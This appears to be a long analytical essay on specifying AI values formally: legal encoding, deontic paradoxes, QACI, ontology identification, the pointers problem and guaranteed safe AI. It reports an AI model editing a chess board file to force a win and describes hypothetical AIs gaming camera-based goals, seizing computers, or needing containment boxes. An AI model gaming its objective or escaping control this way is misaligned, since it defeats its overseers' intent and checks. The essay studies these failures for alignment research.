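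Lindqvist presents the removal of ambiguity as one of the main benefits. But encoding a law requires someone to choose an interpretation, and people choose differently. In an Australian experiment in 2020, three legally trained coders separately translated the same sections of the Copyright Act, and their code was only about 4% alike on average. The following week they spent two hours agreeing on key terms before encoding other sections. The similarity rose to 58%, though they still interpreted some provisions differently. Three people who separately encoded "harm" would probably agree even less, because these coders had worked together before and were translating a statute that judges had been interpreting for decades.

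A mistaken interpretation can also quickly affect many people once it is in code. Australia's "robodebt" system used automated data-matching to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The system contained legal errors, and the government wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. It later settled a class action worth more than $1.8 billion.

### No vehicles in the park

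The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in 1958 why careful drafting can't prevent every such problem. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with the case of a working army truck that veterans want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. Hart said that general words have an "open texture", which means that their meaning settles some cases but not others.

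To encode a rule that bans vehicles, a programmer could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. The rule would then ban motorized wheelchairs and allow a horse and cart. A longer definition can fix both errors but still fail on a new invention, such as a delivery robot that walks.

One reply is that formal rules need not settle every case. Sergot and colleagues suggest adding rules of thumb based on earlier decisions, and courts can handle the cases these don't cover. That works when unclear cases are rare and can wait for a judge, but an AI that acts quickly in unfamiliar situations might face them constantly. Another option is to let the AI learn "vehicle" or "harm" from examples, but then the exact formula contains a learned concept, which might differ from ours.

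### When one duty depends on breaking another

Even if every word were clear, the logic itself could go wrong. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go and help his neighbours, and who ought to tell them he is coming if, and only if, he goes. He doesn't go. The same structure arises with a diamond, where v means that it is in the vault and r that the AI reports "all is well":

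1. The diamond ought to be in the vault: O(v)
2. It ought to be that, if the diamond is in the vault, the AI reports that all is well: O(v → r)
3. If the diamond is not in the vault, the AI ought not to report that all is well: ¬v → O(¬r)
4. The diamond is not in the vault: ¬v

These statements are consistent in English, and none follows from the others. In standard deontic logic, however, lines 1 and 2 give O(r), while lines 3 and 4 give O(¬r). The AI must both send the report and not send it, which is a contradiction in this logic. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the AI could also derive a duty to sell the diamond.

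Rewriting the lines doesn't help. If line 2 becomes v → O(r), it no longer expresses a separate duty. It follows from line 4, because an "if" statement with a false condition is automatically true. If line 3 becomes O(¬v → ¬r), it follows from line 1. But O(¬v → r) also follows from line 1, so the AI has no more reason to admit the loss than to hide it.

Logicians have found several solutions. One makes the condition part of the duty, writing O(r | v) for "r is obligatory given v", so that a duty meant for a full vault doesn't apply to an empty one. The Australian coders used a logic with exceptions, priorities and fallback duties, which can express "keep the diamond in the vault, and if that fails, raise the alarm".

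These repairs handle Chisholm's paradox fairly well, but they don't set the priorities between rules. If a guard can stop a thief only by hurting him, someone must already have decided which rule takes priority, just as someone had to choose L for the utility function.

### Pointing at values instead of writing them

Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal, a non-profit in Europe, to pursue formal-goal alignment, which would give an AI a goal made entirely of mathematics. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* justifies this approach by arguing that an AI must interpret human concepts within its own ontology, and that ontologies "break and reshape as the AI learns and changes". ARC's plan also requires, among other things, a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, even if it is too slow to use in practice.

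Some commenters on Orthogonal's plan objected that their own morality relies on fuzzy recognition and that no formula can capture it. Sotala had said much the same about well-being. Leake's scheme, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), is meant to avoid this problem. Its formula describes what a particular person would have written if asked a certain question, rather than describing values.

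Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, describes the scheme roughly as follows:

1. Before anyone launches the AI, a computer generates a large random file, q. A person opens it and has about a week to save an answer. Because q is noise, the real answer doesn't matter.
2. The formula covers every universe that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones, and searches them for q. Two other large files, one made before q and one after it, help to pick out our own universe. They might contain a copy of Wikipedia.
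3. Wherever the formula finds q, it replaces q with a file of the same length, q′, that asks for a good way of scoring actions.
4. It follows the altered universe forward to the answer that the person would have saved. A digital signature distinguishes this answer from other data.
5. The answer has to be a mathematical expression for a function u, which gives each action open to the AI a score between 0 and 1.

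The AI then looks for an action a with a high average score,

Score(a) = Σ w(h) × u_h(a),

where h is a hypothesis about which universe this is and where the files are, w(h) is its weight, and u_h is the function that the person returns under that hypothesis.

Replacing a file inside a universe needs an exact meaning too. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, use pairs of programs, f and g. Program f splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, and g puts a world back together with a different file:

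f(world) = (q, rest)

f(g(q′, rest)) = (q′, rest)

The second line checks that the new file is where the old one was. Pairs get more weight if they are simple, run quickly and produce worlds that share most of their past with the original.

A week is a short time to work out what is good, so the person can answer with a request to ask themselves another question, with notes attached. Many such weeks can form a network, in which later copies of the person notice if an earlier copy wrote nonsense or had an accident. The person could also define u(a) as the score they would give action a after studying it for a week, so that nobody has to define "harm".

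In reply to a commenter, Orthogonal said that making an AI maximise diamonds is harder than alignment. Designers must define a diamond in any possible physics, whereas a file is just a string of bits. If the person in the scheme wanted a diamond protected, their answers would reflect that wish and their ordinary concept of a diamond.

### Can an AI pursue a goal it cannot compute?

No computer could simulate every possible universe, but *The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) argues that the AI only has to make good guesses about what such a simulation would show. A jeweller can guess what a regular customer would have said last Tuesday about a scratched ring, even though nobody can compute the history of the universe up to that day. The essay also argues that a capable AI will form a good model of human values anyway, so the goal only has to point to them.

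If the pointer is slightly wrong, however, the AI will pursue whatever it does point to. Leake says accidental errors may average out, but another AI, perhaps an alien one, could deliberately fill its part of the universe with forged answers that serve its own ends. The formula therefore gives more weight to answers that appear soon after the question. Leake still lists forgery as an open problem, along with the risk that someone might launch a dangerous AI during the imagined week.

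A commenter on the dialogue worried that the plan would work only with a strongly superintelligent AI, and thought it would be safer to increase the AI's abilities gradually. In reply to a similar concern, Orthogonal has said that scoring actions instead of whole worlds should let a weaker AI give useful but modest outputs, such as written advice. That seems possible, but a weaker AI would be worse at guessing what the formula implies. Nobody has tested either claim, and Leake considers it too dangerous to publish ideas about how to build an AI that pursues such a goal.

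### Whose values?

QACI depends heavily on who opens the file. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target, since some people are sadists. A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* asked what would happen if the person opening the file resembled Mao Zedong or Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud. The essay's writer was 60% confident that both men, and nearly everyone else, would converge on much the same values if they were rational enough, but acknowledged that this leaves a 40% chance of a serious problem.

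The commenter wouldn't trust even their own values after such a process, because someone who receives the "keys-to-the-universe" may come to want different things. They would rather design a social process that most people have good reason to trust, and point the AI at that. This seems wiser than relying on one person, but that social process doesn't exist yet.

The choice of format can also favour some moral views over others. Suppose an owner would rather keep a diamond than lose it, would rather lose it than let a guard die, and thinks no diamond is worth any risk to a life. Standard utility theory assumes continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This implies that the owner would accept some small risk of the guard's death to keep the diamond. The owner wouldn't, so an ordinary utility function can't represent their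 view. When the commenter pointed out that some moral theories don't fit, the essay's writer answered that those theories are almost certainly wrong. That is a substantial moral claim, and the choice of a formal language shouldn't settle it by default.

### Exploiting gaps in a stated objective

An AI could satisfy the temporal-logic formula for the diamond by filling the vault with concrete. The diamond would stay inside and nobody would get hurt, but the owner could never wear it again.

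AI systems already exploit gaps of this kind. In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told AI agents to beat a strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that stored the position of the pieces to give itself a winning position, which made the chess program resign. Few goals are defined more clearly than winning at chess, but the definition assumes that players make only legal moves, and nothing in the set-up enforced this.

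Designers can close each gap as they find it by protecting the file or adding "the owner can take the diamond out on request". This works best when failures are easy to see and do little harm, as in a chess game.

Leake's reply is to use a score that the AI can't change. The value of the formula is a mathematical fact, like the trillionth digit of π, and doesn't depend on any camera or file. This would prevent the kind of cheating in the chess example, but an AI whose only goal is to find a high-scoring action has a reason to seize computers for the search. Leake writes that it would take over the world and kill everyone for this if it could. The plan therefore also requires a box so secure that the AI can affect the world only through its answer.

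### Why the right moral theory would not be enough

LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that an AI could go wrong even if philosophers agreed on a moral theory and programmers encoded it without a mistake, because misalignment often comes from missing information. Suppose one player picks a number, another has to guess it, and both win if the guess is right. The players have identical values, but they will usually lose unless they can talk. Likewise, an AI that shares every value of a diamond's owner could still sell the diamond if it didn't know that it had belonged to the owner's grandmother.

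LaCroix compares formal objectives with early AI programs, which failed partly because programmers had to write every rule by hand. Modern systems learn their behaviour, but their objectives are still fixed formulas that stand in for what people want. Watching people isn't enough to correct these objectives, since many different goals can explain the same behaviour. LaCroix concludes that robust alignment requires communication in language.

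LaCroix argues convincingly that an AI needs a way to find out what people want in a particular case, but less convincingly that only language can provide it. People can also pass on information through demonstrations or formal contracts, and LaCroix offers the weaker fallback conclusion that language is highly valuable for alignment. LaCroix doubts that language models provide the necessary communication, because they learn the form of language without its meaning. But a purely functional grasp of language may be enough to address some kinds of misalignment, as LaCroix acknowledges, and current models can follow long, detailed instructions.

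QACI includes a kind of communication, since its formula consists of questions and answers, but the person who answers is from before the AI's launch. Leake chose this so that the AI can't manipulate the person into giving convenient answers. Leake replies to the worry that this would freeze people's values by saying that a sensible person would ask for a world in which people can keep reflecting and changing their minds. An owner who learns something new about the diamond after the launch would still have to rely on that earlier answer for the AI to take the new information into account.

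## What happens to formal values when the AI's model of the world changes

A formula can refer only to things in some model of the world. The temporal-logic instruction to protect the diamond contains the term "in_vault(diamond)", so it is true or false only in a model that has a diamond and a vault. An AI that learns will eventually replace its model with a better one, which may have no entry for either.

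### Finding the diamond again

Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015) asks how to specify an AI that would make as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because physics seems to define it exactly, which avoids the vagueness of words like "harm".

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers alignment, explains why this is still hard. Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei build an AI whose model of the world is a long list of atoms. Each atom has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it shares bonds with. The amount of diamond is then

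the number of type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four type-6 atoms.

An AI guarding a single diamond could use the same count to check that the diamond is still there. Then the AI learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, none of which has type 6. The count is now zero in every possible future, so the AI has no reason to prefer one plan to another, even though nothing has happened to the diamond. Making the formula work again requires ontology identification, which here means finding what corresponds to a type-6 atom in the new model.

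The programmers could instead forbid the AI to consider any world that isn't made of basic atoms. The AI would still see experimental results that only nuclear physics explains well. Arbital's entry predicts that it would settle on the simplest purely atomic world that fits them, where a giant computer, itself made of basic atoms, simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the AI's sensors. The AI would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside this imaginary computer, and it is hard to say what it would do to our world in the process.

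An AI's model of the world can change even if it already includes nuclear physics and discoveries in fundamental physics are rare. An engineer treats an aeroplane's wing as a shape when calculating lift and as atoms only when the chemistry of the metal matters. An AI would probably also describe the world at several levels, and according to Arbital, it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything more fundamental than quarks. Retraining a network can also rearrange nearly all its internal numbers without changing its predictions, so a formula that refers to those numbers could fail after a routine update.

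A new model can also raise questions that the old goal doesn't answer. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has eight neutrons instead of six and decays into nitrogen over thousands of years. The programmers had only one kind of carbon in mind, so their formula doesn't settle whether a carbon-14 diamond counts as diamond. Arbital's entry compares this to the moral status of chimpanzees. If someone redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, which makes the choice of definition a moral decision.

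This casts doubt on any purely automatic solution. *Implications of automated ontology identification* asks where a program would get information about our values if it learned to match concepts only from people's answers to factual questions. For ordinary carbon, the program may not need that information. Arbital's entry suggests treating the clear cases and the edge cases as separate problems, which seems sensible, although a powerful AI could create many edge cases.

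### De Blanc's mapping between models

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls it an ontological crisis when an AI replaces the model that its goal refers to. In one example, an AI has to keep a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms, but the AI then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects.

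De Blanc's solution leaves the goal as it is and translates each new state of the world into the old ones. The mapping φ spreads a new state s over the old states o, with weights that add up to 1. The value of the new state is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o).

Suppose the old model has two states, "diamond safe" (worth 1) and "diamond gone" (worth 0). If a state in the new model maps to them with weights 0.6 and 0.4, its value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

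The difficult part is choosing the weights. De Blanc chooses them so that either model can stand in for the other. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back with a second mapping, ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should lead to the same sensor readings. A program therefore searches for the φ and ψ that minimise

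Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. Tˣ is a table of how action x changes the state, and A is a table of what the sensors show in each state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when the two are equal.

De Blanc tried this on an AI whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten searches, φ matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It divided the middle square almost evenly between the old second and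 third. The right end was therefore worth 1 and every other square 0, which is what most people would expect.

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This holds for the ends, but the new middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time because the old model has no separate place for it. The loss doesn't matter for an AI whose goal is to reach the right end, though it would if the middle square contained the only thing worth protecting.

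### Where the mapping goes wrong

Suppose the AI's old model has two states, "diamond safe", in which a camera shows the diamond, and "diamond gone", in which it shows an empty pedestal. The new model adds a third state, in which a thief has taken the diamond and faked the video. The sensor terms favour mapping this state to "diamond safe", because the camera shows a diamond in both. The action terms may favour "diamond gone", for example because sending a guard to look would reveal the theft. If the best compromise puts a weight of 0.6 on "diamond safe" and 0.4 on "diamond gone", and the old values of those states were 1 and 0, the hidden theft gets a value of 0.6.

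The AI could then prefer a plan certain to end in a hidden theft, which scores 0.6, over a plan that scores 0.5 because it has a 50% chance of saving the diamond and otherwise leaves an empty pedestal. The 0.6 measures only how much the new state resembles the old "diamond safe". It isn't the probability that the diamond is safe, although it looks like one, because the AI knows that the diamond is gone after a hidden theft.

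The mapping also can't produce values outside the old range, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest values that went into it. If the old model contained no people, the death of a guard would get a value between 0 and 1 like everything else, so the AI could never conclude that the death is worse than losing the diamond.

De Blanc deliberately ignores the names of states and compares only how the states behave and what the sensors show, so some mappings get the same score. Suppose the vault holds two identical diamonds, one of which belonged to the owner's grandmother. A mapping that swaps them scores the same as the correct one, unless both models include the same difference between the stones.

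De Blanc wanted to interest others in the problem, and acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, works only for a certain kind of model, and would take too much computation for large ones. More computation would not fix these faults, because the criterion measures how well the models predict, and two states can lead to similar predictions but differ greatly in value.

### The pointers problem

De Blanc's AI starts with a goal and an old model that programmers have written down. If an AI is supposed to pursue a person's values, the old model is in that person's head. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables, the parts of a person's world model that they infer rather than observe. A diamond's owner infers the stone from patterns of light, but wants the stone itself to be safe, whatever they believe about it. Someone may also want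 a friend who vanished ten years ago to have had a happy life, even if they will never find out.

The inputs to a person's values are latent variables in that person's model of the world, not sense data. They aren't complete physical descriptions either, since people had values before anyone knew about quantum fields. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, these latent variables correspond to in the world or in another mind's model, and what "correspond" means here.

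Some variables in a person's model probably have good counterparts in an AI's model. Wentworth's example is "tree". Trees grow all over the Earth, and looking at one tells an observer something about others, so even an alien could notice the pattern. Diamonds should also do well by this standard, for the reasons behind natural latents, but ghosts do badly. Suppose a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts. An AI that uses the person's model will predict the world badly. If the AI uses a more accurate model, the value may refer to nothing.

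Asking people to compare outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank worlds low when pictures of mass graves appear in the news, but they don't notice a genocide that nobody has photographed. The AI may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news. Watching what people do also misses some values. If someone cares about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, those choices won't reveal it.

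*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) gives a more realistic example than ghosts. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI that modelled each problem separately might treat patients better than any doctor, but its model would contain no "depression" to reduce. It shouldn't settle for convincing people that they are cured instead of treating them, and it would perform poorly if it went back to the cruder human model.

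Wentworth's approach suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski points out that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one. Demski would have the AI use whichever models track the things people care about, by people's own standards. For example, patients can believe that a good psychiatrist judges depression better than they do, and diamond owners already trust a gemmologist's instruments over their own eyes. This works as long as people can tell who the experts are, which gets harder as the experts get further ahead of them.

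There is also a result about when a difference in concepts is harmless. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* represents a person's ontology as a list of features and assumes that

value of an outcome = Σ (how strongly a feature is present) × (how much the person likes it).

An AI's features can represent a person's values even if they differ from the person's own features. This works if each human feature is a weighted sum of the AI's features, and the same translation works for what the person believes when giving feedback. For example, an AI with separate features for natural and laboratory-grown diamonds can add them to get "diamond". With feedback on a wide enough range of cases, it can then learn how much the person values diamonds. But no weighted sum will produce "diamond" if the AI's features leave out whatever distinguishes a diamond from glass.

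### When the model never contains the thing

An AI can predict something very well without clearly representing what people would consider the cause. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that accurately predicted the positions of planets. When they fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation.

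Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the reason. Part of it was that the model received positions as arbitrary tokens, so it had learned only a rough map of space. The researchers gave new models exact coordinates, but this alone did not produce Newton's physics. What a model learned also depended on how many past positions it could see. They measured this with R², which is 1 if a simple linear formula can recover a quantity perfectly from a model's internal representations:

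| Positions the model could see | R² for the shape of the orbit | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Given a long history of positions, the model fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, as Johannes Kepler might have done. Given only two positions, it computed forces, as Isaac Newton would have. The ellipse models predicted better, so training for accuracy alone would favour them. Anyone whose formal goal mentioned force would then have to find force in a model that mostly predicts positions without computing it.

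An R² of 0.9 means the force is still partly recoverable from the ellipse model. The recovered estimate might be good enough for a rough monitor, but it is riskier as a goal, because an AI that pursued it hard would tend to exploit its errors. An AI guarding a diamond might similarly predict its camera images from records of who opened which door, and represent the diamond itself only vaguely.

Some theoretical evidence points the other way. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to recover the workings of an environment from the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent. It also cites Richens and Everitt's result that an agent which can adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. So an AI that could protect a diamond against every kind of theft would have to keep track of the diamond somehow. But that knowledge could be spread across the AI's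 model, with no single item for a formula to refer to.

### Searching for a match

One approach is to describe the diamond by its structure and search each new model for anything that fits. Yudkowsky's description of carbon, with its unnamed Xs, Ys and Zs, is meant for this kind of search. The main advantage over de Blanc's mapping is that a program can repeat the search whenever the model changes, without using the old model.

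The search works only if designers know roughly how the AI's models represent things. Arbital's entry therefore proposes restricting the AI to models in a language of objects, causes and categories, where "diamond" might be category 803,844. The AI could still describe any world it might encounter, but its models would have a form that people can search. However, a language that general can also describe a simulation of a different program. If the simulation predicts best, the representation of diamond will be somewhere inside it, and searching the list of categories won't find it.

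Designers could instead tell the AI that a diamond is whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But that definition would also cover the light, the jeweller who put the stone on display, and a screen that a thief puts in front of the camera to show an image of a diamond.

Even a perfect search needs a good description, and nobody has one for harm.

### Goals made only of mathematics

A goal could also avoid the problem by referring only to things that stay the same when the model changes. The format of an AI's sensor readings is one candidate, since a camera produces the same kind of signal whatever model of physics the AI uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy for it. An AI with the goal of seeing pictures of diamonds could take control of its own camera.

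Formal-goal alignment defines the AI's goal in mathematics rather than in terms of the AI's model of the world. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* calls for a goal that becomes safe at some point before launch and stays safe however much the AI changes afterwards, whereas a goal that refers to parts of the AI's model is safe only until that model breaks down. A commenter objected that even the foundations of mathematics could shift, since philosophers still argue about them. The objection is weak because those arguments hardly ever affect what a particular program outputs.

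A more serious difficulty is that the formula needs its own ontology, because it has to find a person in our world. Leake and Persson sketch one in which every possible universe runs on a quantum Turing machine, an idealised quantum computer. This covers far more than a list of atoms, but if our universe couldn't run on such a machine, the formula would have the same problem as the AI that could consider only atoms. At best, it would find the question file inside a computable imitation of our world, and the AI would follow the answers of the people there.

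Orthogonal argues that a diamond is harder to define than a file. If that's right, defining the file successfully wouldn't show how to define a goal about a diamond, or about anything else in the physical world, without relying on a person's answers.

### Asking when interpretations diverge

An AI that isn't sure what "diamond" means in its new model could keep several interpretations and ask its owner when they disagree. Suppose it has three, and scores two plans under each:

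| Plan | Carbon in a diamond lattice | The same stone as before | Whatever causes the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the stone to a safe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Swap it for a laboratory-grown copy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The AI could average the scores, weighted by how likely each interpretation seems. But if it gives "the same stone" a weight of only 0.05, the swap averages 0.95 and the AI chooses it. Arbital's entry recommends asking the owner instead, because one short question would reveal that they want the original stone.

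*Detect Goodhart and shut down* generalises this idea. It compares strange ways of satisfying a goal to overfitting, where a machine-learning model learns a rule that fits its training data but fails on new data. It argues that similar remedies should help. A common remedy for overfitting is to hold back some data for testing. Similarly, the AI could choose a plan using two interpretations, check it against the third, and stop if the plan fails that check.

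A commenter on *Detect Goodhart and shut down* objects that people want AI systems to find clever solutions, and that no principled line separates these from cheating. The reply is that a plan is cheating if it exploits a difference between the stated goal and the actual one. The distinction is real, but the AI can detect the difference only if at least one of its interpretations captures what the owner actually wants. If all three interpretations had left out the importance of the original stone, the swap would have satisfied all of them and the AI wouldn't have asked.

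The AI also has to know whom to ask, and if its goal defines programmers as things made of basic carbon atoms, it will be unable to identify them after its model of physics changes, just as it was unable to identify the diamond. A commenter on Arbital's entry replied that an AI has to learn what "programmer" refers to from experience anyway, and that the same learning would update the reference when the model changed. The commenter suspected that the problem is partly an artefact of the diamond example, in which people are inclined to write definitions by hand.

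This reply is fairly convincing for systems that learn words from data, as current language models do. After an update, such a system can identify the concept "diamond" again much as it did the first time. But the goal then depends on a learned concept, which could come to track what people would say about the diamond rather than the diamond itself, as in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

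Asking the owner also assumes that they can answer. Most owners could say right away whether they would accept a copy, but Demski describes a harder case, in which someone justifies honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives by the wishes of their ancestors' ghosts. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep all these values, drop them, or try to work out which ones they would have held anyway. They might not trust their own first reaction, and an AI that treated it as final could commit them to values they would reject after more thought.

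## How the two approaches differ, depend on each other and combine

When an AI asks its owner what counts as the diamond, the answer reveals something about the owner's concepts and something about their values. Concept restriction and formal values each try to get one of these right and leave the other open. They also translate in opposite directions:

| | Concept restriction | Formal values |
|---|---|---|
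| What designers translate | The AI's reasoning, into human concepts | Human values, into mathematics, logic or code |
| What stays fixed | The concepts the AI may use | The goal |
| What a person can check | The plan and the reasons for it | The wording of the goal |
| How it fails | The AI tracks something outside the permitted concepts, or has a bad goal and nobody reads the plan in time | The AI satisfies the formula in a way nobody wanted, or the formula stops referring to anything when the AI's model changes |
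| Main cost | Ability on tasks that need other concepts, and people's time for reading | The work of defining in advance everything that matters |

An AI could therefore have human concepts and a bad goal, or a good goal and concepts that nobody else understands.

### Four ways to guard a diamond

Suppose a flood is heading for the vault. The AI guarding the diamond thinks in either human or alien concepts. Its goal is either the one the owner intended, to keep the diamond safe, or a faulty version, to keep a diamond on camera.

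| | Goal: keep the owner's diamond safe | Goal: keep a diamond on camera |
|---|---|---|
| **Human concepts** | The plan is to carry the stone upstairs. A guard reads it and agrees. | The plan is to leave the stone and film a glass copy upstairs. A guard reads it and stops the AI. |
| **Alien concepts** | The plan is thousands of commands to doors, pumps and lifts. Nobody can follow them, but the stone survives. | The plan is thousands of similar commands. The camera shows a glass copy, and the stone is under water. |

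A guard can tell the good goal from the faulty one before the AI acts if the AI reasons in human concepts. With alien concepts, both lists of commands look equally meaningless to the guard, and the camera shows a sparkling stone afterwards whichever goal the AI followed.

A correct formula would save the stone without a guard, but the owner would have to trust the formula, because they couldn't check a plan made in alien concepts. Even human concepts and the right goal may not be enough against a danger that people have no concept for, as with Conitzer's humans and the infected ant colonies.

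### Inferring values from behaviour

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) that an AI will misjudge what people value if it ignores how they understand their situation. Suppose someone keeps a diamond in a drawer next to a small safe. An AI that learns values by watching people might conclude that the owner isn't worried about theft, when the owner may have mistaken the safe for a fridge.

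They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a person's actions to the rewards they are pursuing:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

Here ζ is the sequence of actions, R is a guess about how much the person values each outcome, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The usual method assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture, T, of what each action does. Rane and colleagues let the person plan with a simpler picture, T̃, which they call a construal. The AI then infers the rewards and the construal together:

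P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

They also give a limit on how much reward an AI can lose by ignoring construals:

loss ≤ γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch between T and T̃)

|R|max is the largest reward for a single step, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. If |R|max is 1, γ is 0.9 and the mismatch is 0.1, the loss is at most 9. This is a ceiling, however, and sometimes an uninformative one. When someone mistakes an open passage for a wall, the mismatch has its highest possible value, 2. For any γ above 0.5, the ceiling is then higher than any loss that could occur. The case for modelling construals therefore depends more on the examples.

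In the main example, simulated people walk across a grid to a pink or a yellow goal. Blocks stand in the way, and some have notches that people can walk through if they notice them. One simulated person preferred pink but didn't notice notches. This person went to pink in the one grid where it could be reached without a notch and settled for yellow in the other two. The usual method concluded with confidence that the person preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. That inference depended on the one grid, because in the other two the person behaved exactly like someone who prefers yellow.

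The researchers showed the same walks to 100 people. In this difficult case, 70% inferred the preference for pink, and in three easier cases at least 98% were right. People's judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the usual one, though each correlation comes from only four cases.

The joint method's task was easy because it only involved inferring whether a person noticed notches and which of two goals they liked. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless more features. Overlooking a notch is also closer to missing a fact than to having a different ontology.

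Even if the argument holds for real ontologies, it supports only a weaker requirement than concept restriction, which is that an AI must represent the owner's concepts to interpret what the owner does. The AI can still plan with its own, more accurate picture, and probably should, because a guard that also mistook the safe for a fridge would be less useful.

### Extending concepts to new cases

Eliciting latent knowledge is partly a way to avoid teaching an AI human values, because the AI would only answer factual questions and people would judge its plans themselves. In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, AI safety educator Robert Miles argues that answers to such questions can't teach an AI how to apply human concepts in very unfamiliar situations. When people meet something strange enough, they revise their concepts in ways that depend on what they care about.

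Suppose an AI proposes to scan the diamond atom by atom, destroy it, and build an identical one on the pedestal. Would the diamond still be on the pedestal? A dealer might say yes, because the new stone would look the same and fetch the same price. Someone who inherited the diamond from a grandmother might say no. The two could have agreed about every earlier case involving a theft, a glass copy or a new setting, so a record of those answers wouldn't have revealed the difference.

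Miles's argument for this is short and isn't a proof. One reply is that the AI could leave the owner to decide what counts as the diamond, by reporting that the atoms are new but their arrangement is the same. That would work well here, but a complicated plan changes too many details for the AI to mention them all. To pick out the ones the owner would want to hear about, it needs some idea of what the owner values.

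Even if values and concepts depend on each other, children manage to learn them because they learn both at once and familiar cases settle most questions about each. Joint inference does something similar on a very small scale. The mutual dependence is more of a problem for designers who want to finish one task before they start the other. A list of permitted concepts written before launch may not cover the rebuilt diamond, while a formula probably will, but nobody may have considered whether its answer is right.

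### A world model, a specification and a proof

Some schemes use human concepts in one part of a system and formal values in another. The most ambitious is guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues introduced in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically what the AI's actions would do.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
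- A verifier proves that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The specification for guarding a diamond might require that, over the next month, the chance of losing the stone or injuring anyone stays below one in a thousand. The AI would submit each plan with a proof that the plan meets the specification. Finding the proof could be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. The AI wouldn't need to be interpretable, so the owner could accept thousands of incomprehensible commands to doors and pumps if they came with a valid proof.

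The owner would still have to trust the world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to understand it. One of their suggestions is to favour theories that survive translation into natural language and back. This is the same round-trip translation, applied to the verifier's world model rather than to the AI's own reasoning.

A proof is also only as good as the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. A plan that someone has proved safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

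(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.001 per hour, that gives 98% for a day but only 49% for a 30-day month. The real figure could be much higher, since many errors in the model would do no harm, but the proof wouldn't show that.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier would have to show that the plan is safe in every case. This removes the need for an accurate model of how burglars behave. But if the list includes a trusted guard smashing the diamond with a hammer, no plan that lets the guard near the diamond will pass.

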